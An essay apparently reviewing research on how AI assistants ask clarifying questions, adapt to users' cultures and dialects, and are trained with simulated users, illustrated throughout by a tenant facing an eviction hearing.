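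This reply connects the hearing to what the tenant cares about, a warm home for the boy without having to move. The text of the paper would probably show which court it is, and so roughly where the tenant lives, and anything they have to do before the 20th. The assistant still doesn't know whether the heating failed before the first short payment, but it can ask later because the answer wouldn't change the advice to go to the hearing.

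The scraps invite a guess:

> It sounds like your landlord has given you until 20 March to pay. Would you like me to write him a letter offering to pay in instalments?

The tenant might well say yes, and spend the next nine days waiting for the landlord's answer. "Can you give me more detail?" would be safer but not very useful, because it doesn't tell the tenant which detail is missing. A good reply can be almost as short as the message:

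> I can't tell yet what the paper is. If it's from a court, 20 March may be the date of a hearing, and you could lose the flat if you don't go. What does it say at the very top?

The assistant uses the tenant's word "paper" instead of "letter" or "summons". If the tenant can't read the heading, a photo of the paper with the names covered might work, or the assistant could ask who brought it.

The pasted notice creates the opposite problem, because the document is clear but the person has written only "what do I do". A poor reply might be accurate from start to finish:

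> This is a notice of petition in a non-payment proceeding. The petitioner is your landlord and you are the respondent. "Recover possession" means the landlord wants to take back the premises. "Costs" are expenses that the court may order the losing party to pay.

It reads like a glossary, and leaves the tenant's question unanswered. The assistant could instead write:

> Your landlord is asking a court for the flat back and for January and February's rent. You're due in Part C at 9:30 a.m. on 20 March, and if you don't go, the judge may decide without you. It would help to speak to a housing lawyer before then if you can. The notice gives only your landlord's side. You can start yours with the rent, the flat itself, what you'd like to happen, or anything else.

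The last sentence gives a hesitant person a few places to start without requiring a story. The tenant doesn't have to choose yet between staying, getting more time and leaving without a debt. That choice makes more sense once the assistant has explained the options, because people may not know what they want until they know what is possible.

### Checking the account together

After a few more messages, the assistant should say what it has understood so far. For the tenant who wrote in scraps, that might look like this:

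> Here's what I have. In January they cut your hours and you were short on the rent. The heating went off, but I don't know when. Your sister said to keep some back, and you did. You were short again in February, partly because of your hours. The court paper came on Tuesday. What have I got wrong or left out?

This keeps both reasons for the missing rent. Going back over the facts may help the model too, as it did in Laban and colleagues' tests.

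Participants in the voice study were generally willing to correct the system once they could see what it had understood. Some noticed errors in the diagrams that they had missed while talking, and a few wanted to edit the diagram during the conversation. But Jayasiriwardene and colleagues think managing a diagram would be too much work for everyday users. They recommend short spoken summaries instead, such as one that describes walking to the station at 8 a.m. and ends with "did I get that right?"

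A spoken summary is a good idea, but that ending is a yes/no question, and the easiest reply is yes. "What have I got wrong?" implies that the assistant expects to have made a mistake, which may make it easier to point one out. Someone who hasn't paid close attention to the summary could still just answer "nothing".

The order of events matters when the assistant drafts a list of dates for the hearing. It could then ask, "When did the heating stop? If you don't have a date, what else was happening around then?" The tenant might remember that it was the week of the boy's school trip, and the school can supply the date. "Was the heating already off the first time you were short?" would be quicker to answer, but it leads the tenant toward the more convenient answer, which the tenant may have to defend before a judge.

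### The case against asking more

Most participants' comments suggest that they liked talking to the voice assistant in the Sydney study. The researchers counted 29 comments about how natural the conversation felt, more than on any other topic they coded. One person said that its follow-up questions "made sense", but problems began when people pushed back.

The assistant often repeated itself instead of adapting, which drew 12 comments. One participant who had already given a fixed schedule heard the same question about three times and felt they were talking to someone who didn't understand them. "Humans don't ask things twice," another said. A third kept saying they didn't need the assistant's help, but it kept trying to schedule a walk for them.

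Participants also commented 17 times that the conversation was too long. Those who had got stuck in these loops wanted it cut to two or three minutes, while some who had not got stuck thought the length was perfect. This is weak evidence, because there were only 16 participants and no comparison with a different assistant, but it suggests that people object more to being ignored than to the number of questions.

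Jayasiriwardene and colleagues blame the assistant's design. A separate program moved it through a series of goals, such as collecting event times and confirming the schedule, and the language model wrote replies to suit the current goal. The assistant could therefore sound flexible while behaving like a form. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such program, but a legal-aid organisation that needs answers to certain questions could easily build one.

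If someone declines to answer, the assistant should say what it will assume and move on. If the tenant won't discuss money, for example, the assistant could reply, "We can leave that out. I'll go by what the notice says you owe. What's your plan for the 20th?" The tenant doesn't have to explain why they refused, and the assistant can still find out what they plan to do.

People may write less, or agree without meaning it, instead of pushing back openly. Psychotherapists count both as possible signs of a rupture, a moment when the relationship between therapist and client becomes strained. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each containing at least one rupture. They tested ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking, and asked 22 mental health experts to judge the replies.

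The models matched the researchers' label for each rupture more often than the experts did. But the experts rated the models' replies as only moderately effective, partly because the models moved on to solving the problem too soon. The experts' own suggestions more often acknowledged how the client felt and explored it openly. The scenarios were scripted, so we don't know whether the experts' suggestions would have kept a real client talking.

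An assistant can't fully copy that approach with someone who has nine days before a hearing. But if the tenant's replies shrink to "yes" and "ok", another fact-finding question probably won't help. The assistant could write, "I've asked you a lot. The main thing is to be there on the 20th. Is there something you'd rather talk about?"

Questions also take time, and companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. Yang and colleagues note that unnecessary questions interrupt a conversation and make it worse. In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 as doing complex work with "less back and forth". The model could show its plan at the start so that users could correct it midway.

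Stating a plan is often a good substitute for asking a question. A programmer who sees the wrong file name in a plan will stop the assistant at once. Stating a plan works less well with someone who assumes that the assistant knows best, because they may accept a bad plan as readily as they would agree to a bad question. The tenant, for example, may not know that a plan to negotiate with the landlord leaves out the most important step.

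Every answer also reveals something private, such as an arrest history or the name, address and debts on a court paper. An assistant should therefore ask only for what it needs, such as the paper's heading or a copy with the names removed, and give the reason if it isn't obvious.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can save people from answering the same questions again. Some of the Yolŋu patients in Darwin would have welcomed that from hospital staff. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want.

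But people tell an assistant things for a particular purpose. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who mentioned a pregnancy in one conversation and later asked for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out. Similarly, if the tenant later wants help with an email asking the employer for more hours, the assistant shouldn't mention the court case or the boy's asthma unless the tenant wants them in.

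## Should an assistant fit its questions to a user's culture?

The replies suggested for the tenant depend on what the tenant writes and leaves out, not on where the tenant comes from. A human adviser who had worked in the tenant's neighbourhood for years might also take local customs into account, knowing, for instance, that people there find a blunt question about money insulting. Whether an assistant should try to do the same depends on how much it can know about a user's expectations and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

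### Four policies

The simplest policy is to use one careful style with everybody. The assistant would ask open questions in plain words and avoid wordings that confuse some people, such as "Didn't you tell him?" It wouldn't have to guess anyone's culture, so nobody would be questioned badly because of a wrong guess. Research on culture would still be useful, because it shows designers which questions cause confusion. A lawyer who puts two alternatives in separate sentences for an Aboriginal witness makes the question clearer for other witnesses too.

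People who favour adapting to a user's presumed culture reply that no style is neutral. Inviting someone to talk at length about their feelings is itself a convention about how to talk, and it didn't suit the Swedish man on sick leave. Some languages have no neutral way to address someone. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that Korean has a complex system of honorifics that reflects social rank, so an assistant has to choose how polite to be. If designers don't make such choices deliberately, users get the habits of whoever produced most of the training data.

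An assistant could instead adapt only to what the person does in the conversation, which is direct evidence about that person. If an open question gets a three-word answer, the assistant tries a specific one, whatever the person's nationality.

Or the assistant could ask people how they would like to proceed, since they know things it can't observe. For example, a tenant might want very short messages because the landlord's brother is in the room.

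### Do models know the norms?

Adapting by culture only works if models know what people in different places consider appropriate. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 short conversations, combining six situations, such as accepting food or giving criticism, with eight relationships, such as neighbours or boss and employee. Each had five possible replies along a scale. For example, when a friend asks what changed after a failed exam, the replies range from proud to humble.

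Researchers asked three people from each of eight countries to choose the replies they found most appropriate, and used their choices to set a range of acceptable replies for each country. They then told five models the country, situation and relationship, and asked them to choose replies. On average, 64.2% of the models' choices fell within the American range and 63.8% within the Dutch one, compared with 52.1% for Japan and 49.2% for India. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.8% for the United States but 45.8% for both Japan and India.

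These scores are less informative than they look. In the researchers' example, the range accepts three of the five replies, so a random choice would be right 60% of the time. The more a country's three raters disagreed, the wider its range and the easier it was to choose a reply within it, so some of the gap between countries may reflect how much the raters happened to agree.

The raters' choices also depended on who was talking to whom. Indian raters, for example, favoured more gratitude at work than within the family. An assistant is neither a relative nor a boss, so even a model with a perfect score might not predict which norm a user would apply to it. The models also only had to choose a reply, which is very different from questioning someone about a problem.

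### What a profile says about one person

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how models use a description of a user. They compared the answers of 1,000 respondents to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and priorities, with the answers seven models gave. The models answered with no information about the person, with a profile that included details such as age, education and continent, or with a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile sought career or investment advice.

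The table shows four of the models. A match of 1 is perfect. The figures for conversations are averages across the two kinds of advice.

| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the person, no information | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Match, profile | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Match, conversation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Closer to the group's typical answers than the person was, profile | 80.8% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 55.3% |
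| The same, conversation | 32.4% | 40.0% | 71.7% | 43.8% |

Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, but they also pulled most models' answers towards those of the person's group. If a model reproduced the natural variety within groups, the percentages in the last two rows would be about 50%. Zhong and colleagues call any excess over that stereotyping, though it is partly what a sensible forecaster would do. The problem is that a profile contains so little information about one person. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, education and continent can hardly do better than guess near the average.

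Conversations reduced the pull towards the group in all seven models. Real conversations had a similar effect on three of the four models tested with them. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched the person slightly less well after a conversation than with no information. A chat about investments probably doesn't reveal much about someone's views on religion. An assistant that adapts to the conversation may avoid some stereotypes, but it shouldn't draw conclusions about topics that never came up.

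The study measured values, not how people describe a problem, but a group label can mislead about that too, as it would have for most of the children in Hyon and Sulzby's sample.

An instruction such as "Chinese clients give their reasons before their request" would be more useful to an assistant as one possible explanation for a puzzling message, whoever wrote it, than as a rule for reading messages from people with Chinese names. Young's recordings give the generalization some support, but someone with a Chinese name may begin with "I want to sue my landlord". An assistant that applied the rule might treat that request as background and wait for the real point.

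The assistant may also be wrong about the culture. *CCBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that knew a user's name fell back on the assumptions of a majority culture. Even a correct guess may not help. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models identified a user's background almost perfectly from one or two cues, but did not always answer in the units of measurement the user would use.

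An assistant can adapt units fairly safely, because the user can easily spot a mistake. Dates are riskier. If the tenant writes that a repairman came on 3/2, the assistant could guess from the tenant's spelling whether this means 3 February or 2 March, but it should ask if the date is going into a list that a judge will read.

### What models infer from dialect and fluency

An assistant with no profile of a user can still pick up their background from the way they write. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues gave models texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. The models associated the African American versions with more negative adjectives, and in hypothetical cases gave their speakers harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. The prejudice persisted in larger models and after further training on human feedback.

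Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended this method to housing, with ten newer models. Each model was given a role, such as a landlord choosing a tenant, and a sentence, and assigned probabilities to words such as "reliable" or "lazy" as descriptions of the speaker. In the landlord role, Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative words by about 20% on average compared with Standard American English. African American English also raised it, mostly when the speaker was being assessed as a neighbour or roommate. Nigerian Standard English lowered it.

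Those effects were only modestly larger than the effect of changing whether the speaker liked red or blue. Pidgin also raised the probability of both words in some pairs of opposites, such as "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than consistent prejudice. The researchers measured word probabilities, so we don't know whether the models would have rejected anyone.

Dialect bias may matter more when a model compares people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger differences when models judged texts in two dialects together than when they judged each alone, and naming the dialect widened the differences further. A legal-aid office therefore has reason to be especially careful if it uses a model to rank clients' messages by urgency.

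A user's identity can also affect the advice a model gives. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real people's earlier chatbot conversations ahead of identical questions about health, law, benefits and pay. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on slightly under half of the medical questions, though the differences did not always favour the same group. Both models tested were more likely to tell Black users than white users to seek medical help, and less likely to tell older people to do so than younger people with the same symptoms.

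The title overstates the evidence. Some users may have stated their identity, and many had been asked to discuss their values or something controversial, so the models' answers may have depended on what people said rather than how they said it. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions for which the models' answers were least certain. Still, an earlier chat about politics shouldn't affect whether a model advises someone with chest pain to see a doctor.

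Fluency is a separate problem. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models of the time did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. When one aspect of the English was a point better on a four-point scale, replies were 0.04 to 0.14 points better out of five. By comparison, replies from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better.

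When two requests had similar meanings, how well each was organised had almost no effect on the quality of the reply. That is mildly encouraging for people who write in a circular or fragmentary way, although asking for help with an essay is very different from explaining an eviction. However, the models tended to give less organised replies to poorly organised requests and to use a limited vocabulary when the request did, though they did not copy spelling mistakes.

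Adapting to how a person writes can turn into copying them. A tenant who writes in fragments may want short questions, but a letter the assistant drafts to the landlord's lawyer should suit the lawyer. Copying can also offend. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who wrote to ChatGPT informally and felt "a bit offended" when it replied informally too, because the user had thought of it as an assistant and it now sounded like a friend.

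### When people adapt to the machine

Users often reword a prompt after a poor answer. Oh and colleagues argue that people whose habits of communication differ from those common in the training data have to do this more often, and they call the extra work a "cultural prompt engineering tax". A user might have to add "Reply in Korean" to message after message because the model keeps switching to English. Someone who normally mixes two languages in a sentence, as many bilingual people do, might have to stick to one. Advice to write better prompts leaves all this work to the user.

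They also describe how the problem could get worse. If people who find the rewording tiresome stop using the assistant, companies collect less data from them, and later models suit the remaining users even better.

This is a position paper without an experiment, so it doesn't show how large the tax is or who is most affected. The results on fluency support part of its argument, since a person who gets a worse first answer has to spend more time correcting it. But they don't show that culture is the cause, because a tired native speaker typing on a phone may have to do the same extra work.

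An assistant's drafts can also change how people write. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied this with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. Each employee wrote three emails to an imagined boss in their own language, including a request for a favour, a disagreement and a refusal. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two they could edit an AI draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic.

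The researchers counted markers such as hedges, apologies and polite requests per 100 words. The Japanese participants used more of them than the Americans when writing alone. The Japanese emails had 3.70 fewer markers than before with a direct draft, and changed by only 0.23 with an apologetic one. The American emails gained 4.90 with the apologetic draft and changed by 0.53 with the direct one.

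Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone ended up close to the draft, so the people who started furthest from it moved the most. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft.

The experiment probably also overstates how much people would change in everyday use. The researchers chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible, and nobody sent the emails. The analysis also left out people who hadn't asked for both drafts, which removed about a third of the Americans, including some who said they preferred to write from their own feelings. The researchers didn't check whether participants wrote differently afterwards. But the experiment does show that people edit a draft very little once they have accepted it, even when its style isn't theirs.

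### Asking people what they prefer

Sakai and colleagues leave open whether assistants should adapt their style automatically or let users control it. An assistant that adapts automatically can stereotype people, guess wrong or seem to mimic them, while letting users control the style gives them one more thing to do.

People may also find the question hard to answer. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) argue in *Beyond Value Elicitation* that values are often unspoken and depend on context, so they watched what people chose in role-playing games and discussed the choices with them instead of using a list of values. Preferences about questioning are probably similar. Few tenants could say whether they like a direct or an indirect style, and someone eager to please might accept whichever style the assistant mentioned.

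Choosing a next step is easier. The assistant could write, "You can tell me about it in any order, or I can ask you one thing at a time. How would you like to start?" If the tenant starts talking about the boy's asthma, that answers the question. The tenant can change their mind later.

These studies don't compare the four policies directly, but they most strongly support starting with a careful common style and adjusting it to what the person does, while asking about choices that would be hard to undo or that only the person can make. An assistant's guess about someone's culture is a poor basis for choosing questions, but what the person says about their culture can be useful. For example, if the tenant says that discussing debt with a stranger is shameful in their family, the assistant should take that into account.

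### Following an account without accepting it

An assistant can adapt to the way a person tells a problem and still check what they say. The tenant who begins with the boy's asthma soon mentions the sister who kept rent back. The assistant can ask, "What did your sister do before she kept the rent back?" She may have written to her landlord or got advice from a lawyer first. The answer helps the assistant judge whether her example applies here, without making the tenant start again from January.

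An orderly account needs the same testing. The model accepted a wrong theory from the client who thought an employer owed a bonus, and a neat chronology would not have corrected it. An assistant also should not go easier on a doubtful claim because it thinks the person's culture dislikes disagreement. The judge may well challenge the claim, and the tenant is better off hearing about the weakness beforehand.

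Form and content are harder to separate in rewriting. Havaldar and colleagues say their proud and humble replies carry the same message, but in the proud one the friend also predicts passing every future exam. In the email experiment, the researchers chose two drafts for their difference in style, but the direct one requests leave from Wednesday to Friday, while the apologetic one requests Thursday evening to Sunday and calls the request selfish. An employee who picked a draft for its style could therefore request the wrong days.

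A polite phrase in a court statement can hurt a person's case. A tenant who writes "I'm sorry I didn't pay what I owed" sounds respectful but concedes owing the full amount.

### Who decides on the orderly version?

Courts and clinics can reasonably ask for an account in a particular form. A judge needs to know the dates of events and what was paid, and a doctor needs to know when a pain began. The assistant should hear the person's own version first, as with an asylum seeker's story, then explain what the institution needs and why, and offer to help produce it.

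The person should decide whether to have a second version and what goes into it. If the tenant wants to open with the boy's asthma, the assistant can warn that the judge may want to hear about the payments first, and suggest one sentence about the boy followed by the dates. If the tenant still wants to say more about him, that is the tenant's choice, because the tenant has to appear in court.

Keeping the original also guards against other people's mistakes. Abdullah and Orji cite 2019 research by Jones and colleagues, who found that official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the legal record.

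Showing the tenant a finished statement and asking "Is this all right?" gives them little control over it, because people keep much of a draft they are shown. The assistant should point out each change that could affect the meaning, and leave the most disputed sentence for the tenant to write. It could fill in the dates and payments, then ask, "How would you explain to the judge why you kept some of the rent back?"

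## How are models trained to ask, and which way of talking does the training reward?

An assistant's training largely determines whether it asks the tenant to explain the missing rent or makes up an explanation. Once a model has learned to produce text, people or other models compare two replies to the same message, and the developer trains the model to write more replies like the preferred ones. Replies that ask questions tend to do badly in these comparisons.

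### Why a question tends to lose

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the tenant's fragmentary message. One gives a page of sensible advice about negotiating with a landlord, and the other asks what is written at the top of the paper. The advice looks more helpful. The comparison ends before the tenant can answer, so the rater never learns that the paper came from a court.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this is why models pick one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer that. When asked about "football", for example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one sport.

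*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that in UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked replies, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count included every question, even a polite "Anything else?", so it doesn't show that raters disliked clarifying questions in particular. But the paper also found that training on preferences made models less likely to check that they had understood, with every model and training method tested.

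### Rewarding what a question leads to

One remedy is to judge a question by what happens after it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) did this with three models. The first asked questions, the second played a person with invented preferences, and the third, which could see those preferences, wrote an ideal answer to the person's request. The questioner held ten short conversations about each request, and the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained the questioner on these conversations, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so the researchers had to include answers too. A successor, *TO-GATE* (2025), also penalises questions that don't help.

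Zhang, Knox and Choi score a model's clarifying question by putting it to several simulated users who meant different things by the same words. Each user answers, the model replies again, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If three out of four people who ask about football mean the American game, an answer about American football scores 3/4, while a question that separates the two games can score 4/4. The direct answer wins any tie, which discourages needless questions.

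In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) simulated several ways a conversation might continue after each reply, and rewarded the reply according to how those conversations turned out. The reward combined success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write. In a trial with 201 people writing documents, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

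In all three methods, the reward for a question depends on a simulated user's answer. If the simulated user responds well to only some kinds of question, the model will learn to ask those.

### Requests with pieces removed

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced a test, VagueBench, and a training method, DialogGRPO. They started with about 100,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were clear and detailed enough to answer without a clarifying question. Language models split each request into an average of 1.36 goals and 4.63 details, then removed some of these.

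In one example, a user wants a Japanese restaurant with a private room near University Avenue in Palo Alto, for a business dinner at about $120 a head. The barest version of the request is just "Palo Alto Japanese food". A milder version of each request keeps the details but leaves out what the user wants done with them. Because the researchers know exactly what they removed, they can count how much of it a model recovers.

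The seven models tested rarely began with a question. They did so in 0.8% to 8.8% of cases on the milder versions, and on the barest ones in between 1.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 10.8% (GPT-5.4). Slightly older Gemini and Claude models had asked too often in Luo and colleagues' test, but each conversation in that test already contained a clarifying question. Models seem much less inclined to ask a first question than to ask another.

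These low rates partly depend on what counts as asking. If a reply gives a substantive answer and ends with an optional question, VagueBench counts it as an answer and stops the conversation. An assistant that told the tenant to go to the hearing and then asked which town the flat was in might be marked as not asking. A list of Japanese restaurants is also a reasonable first reply to "Palo Alto Japanese food", since the user can mention the private room afterwards. Two graduate students thought at least 96% of a sample of the stripped requests called for a question, but they could also see the complete requests, which makes the gaps look more obvious.

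VagueBench measures efficiency by the number of hidden units a model recovers per question:

units recovered per question = (goals recovered + details recovered) / questions asked

A model that recovers three units with four questions scores 0.75. Only conversations in which the model asked a question count, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparently excellent score of 0.80 on the barest requests comes from about nine conversations out of 250.

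The test also scores coverage from 0 to 1 by comparing the final answer with the complete request. The score falls if the answer misses something the user wanted or assumes something they didn't say.

### How DialogGRPO scores each question

A reward given only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's questions helped. DialogGRPO solves this by mapping out possible conversations in advance as a set of states, each defined by the units the model has learned so far. At each state, a second model with access to the hidden units proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each of them.

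The conversation continues to a new state only when a question recovers something. Other questions stay on the map as bad examples. Asking about the area and then the budget leads to the same knowledge as asking in the opposite order, so the researchers merge the two states and keep the shorter history. The map is a directed acyclic graph, so paths can join but never loop back.

The reward for a useful question has two parts:

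reward = α × min(*n*, cap) + average of (*F* − λ*L*) over possible continuations

Here *n* is the number of new units and α is the value of each one. The cap stops a single productive question from dominating training. In the second part, *F* is the coverage of the final answer, *L* is the number of further questions, and λ is the penalty for each. A question that recovers nothing gets the average later value at that state, minus λ.

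The method then compares the questions proposed at the same state. Each question's advantage, *A*, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model learns from each question with weight exp(*A*/β), so a smaller β favours the best questions more strongly. The map is complete before training starts, so training doesn't need a simulated user to answer questions.

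The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, before training, with an instruction that encouraged it to ask, and after DialogGRPO.

| | Original | Instructed to ask | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the goal is hidden | 1.6% | 38.4% | 88.4% |
| Asks about the barest requests | 2.0% | 47.2% | 91.2% |
| Asks about complete requests | 1.6% | 42.8% | 5.2% |
| Units per question, barest requests | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
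| Coverage, goal hidden | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Coverage, barest requests | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Coverage, complete requests | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The instruction made the model ask nearly everyone more questions, including people who had already said everything. The training taught it to distinguish those people from the ones who had more to say.

Coverage rose by 0.16 even on complete requests, where there was nothing left to find out. Some of the improvement on vague requests, which Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit to the questions, must therefore come from better answers. Coverage rose by 0.15 when only the goal was hidden, so the questions may have added little there. It rose by 0.29 on the barest requests, which suggests that the questions did help with those.

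Without the first part of the reward, the model recovered up to 0.08 fewer units per question, because it had less reason to ask for several things at once. Removing the second part reduced coverage by 0.06 to 0.07.

### A trial with real people

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also trained a model to recover missing details, but tested it on people. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a request for an image. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in this description.

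Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when a simulated user answered every question, with the number of questions unchanged. Without questions, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing.

The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. They hoped it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, it recovered slightly less than the version trained with patient ones (65.9% compared with 69.1%).

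In the human trial, 76 people each looked at six photographs and tried to get an assistant to produce matching images. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. Over 456 rounds, they answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the original. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers to them about 17 words longer, but its rounds took 440 seconds rather than 534. The trained model's images were also closer to the photographs by an automatic measure of similarity.

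People may have stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because long questions were tiring. The trial didn't measure how hard the task felt.

The trained model also asked fewer yes/no questions and more open ones, such as "What should be included in the background?" People replied in fuller sentences and hedged less. These findings come from a language model's summaries of the conversations, not from counts, but they are consistent with the longer answers. The shift is encouraging because people can't answer an open question by simply agreeing.

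The task suited this kind of question because all the participants were native English speakers, had the photograph in front of them, and could describe its background and foreground in any order. A photograph has no events to put in order, such as a first short payment or a sister's advice, so the trial can't show whether the same method would help someone explain how a problem developed.

### Which invitations get an answer?

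The simulated user in VagueBench reveals a hidden unit only if the question matches it, and never volunteers anything else. If a question matches nothing, the simulated user gives a reply such as "I'm not sure about that". These rules make the test repeatable and stop a model from getting a high score by saying "Tell me everything" to everyone.

But they also build in the norm that the assistant chooses the topics and the user supplies the items. Suppose the tenant writes only "I need help with my flat" and has six hidden units: the lost hours, the failed heating, the rent kept back, the court paper, the date of the hearing and the wish to stay. If the assistant says "Tell me how this came about", the rule-bound user deflects, because the invitation names none of the six.

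Another tenant might respond to the invitation with, "They cut my hours, then the heating went off, so I kept some of the rent back," which supplies three units. This tenant volunteers linked facts when invited to, but answers specific questions as briefly as the rule-bound user does.

The table applies DialogGRPO's reward to both tenants, with invented settings of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 and a cap of at least three units. It assumes that each later question recovers one more unit and that the final answer covers everything.

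| What the assistant says | Units, rule-bound tenant | Reward | Units, volunteering tenant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how this came about." | 0 | 0.725 | 3 | 1.15 |
| "Has anything in the flat stopped working?" | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| "Have you had any papers, and what do you want to happen?" | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |

With the rule-bound tenant, the two-part question is best and the invitation is worst. If β is 1, the two-part question gets more than 11 times the weight of the invitation in training. With the volunteering tenant, the same invitation gets about 3.4 times the weight of the two-part question. If the cap were two units, the third fact would also earn no immediate reward, although it would still save a question later.

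Both tenants resemble real people. The Swedish man on sick leave said little in reply to open invitations, while Smith's clients often told part of their story without being asked. Training a model only with the first kind of user doesn't reward it for learning to listen to the second.

The simulated user in the image study has a similar norm. It is instructed to answer open-ended questions that don't ask about anything specific with "Ask me about one specific thing." When Pranav M R and colleagues checked the patient-trained model's conversations, they found that 81% of the hidden details in the answers came from questions that named a topic, such as the background, but not the detail itself. Only 1% were volunteered. So the training discouraged both yes/no questions and letting the person pick the topic. Marvel and colleagues would have called the questions that named a topic redirections.

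Even rules about combining questions vary. VagueBench's user answers every part of a two-part question, while the image study's user is told to answer only the most relevant part. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling model whose training added penalties for asking two or more questions in one reply and for making people choose between the assistant's own interpretations. Such a model would therefore lose points for the question that got the most from the rule-bound tenant.

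VagueBench keeps only requests that stand on their own and state a clear task, often with a precise verb such as "summarise". The tenant who begins with the boy's asthma never says what the assistant should do, so that message would probably be excluded. Every vague request in the test is a complete, orderly one with pieces missing, and none begins as a circular account.

Merging states also removes the order in which the person said things. That is fine for a restaurant's area and budget, but the order can matter for the tenant's heating and rent.

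A more practical problem is that DialogGRPO doesn't continue a conversation after a question that recovers nothing. The training teaches the model that such a question is bad but gives it no practice in what to do next. Someone who answers "I'm not sure" may need a different kind of question, and most of the medical interviewing models that Niu and colleagues tested did poorly in that situation.

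### Changing the simulated users

The most direct remedy would be to train a model with simulated users who follow different rules about what they volunteer. One might answer only specific questions, another might tell linked facts when invited, and a third might reveal something important only after the assistant had acknowledged their first statement. Researchers could give all of them the same six facts, so that they differed only in how they told them.

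Nobody has tested this exact proposal, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, show that the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and compared them with the original in a study with 283 people. The copy trained with a model told to play a user won 51% of its comparisons, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

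Giving the role-playing model different personalities, such as an impatient one, helped on a separate test based on real requests, but less than learning from real messages did. However, real messages come from people who already use chatbots, and a model that learns from them may mostly reproduce the most common ways of writing.

Designers could instead specify styles directly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) lists attributes for simulated users that include how fully they answer and whether they keep to one topic or jump between points. Such descriptions risk bringing back the old ranking. The second attribute is called "Topic Coherence", and a user who jumps between topics would presumably score low on it, even if the topics were as closely linked as Deena's coat, bag and baby.

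Training on a mix of styles also doesn't guarantee that a model serves all of them. If the model can't tell the two kinds of tenant apart, the invitation earns more than the two-part question, under the rewards in the table, only when at least about 65% of tenants volunteer information. Below that, the model should still learn to avoid the invitation. The model might do better to try the invitation once and ask something specific if it fails, but to teach that, DialogGRPO would have to continue conversations past a failed question.

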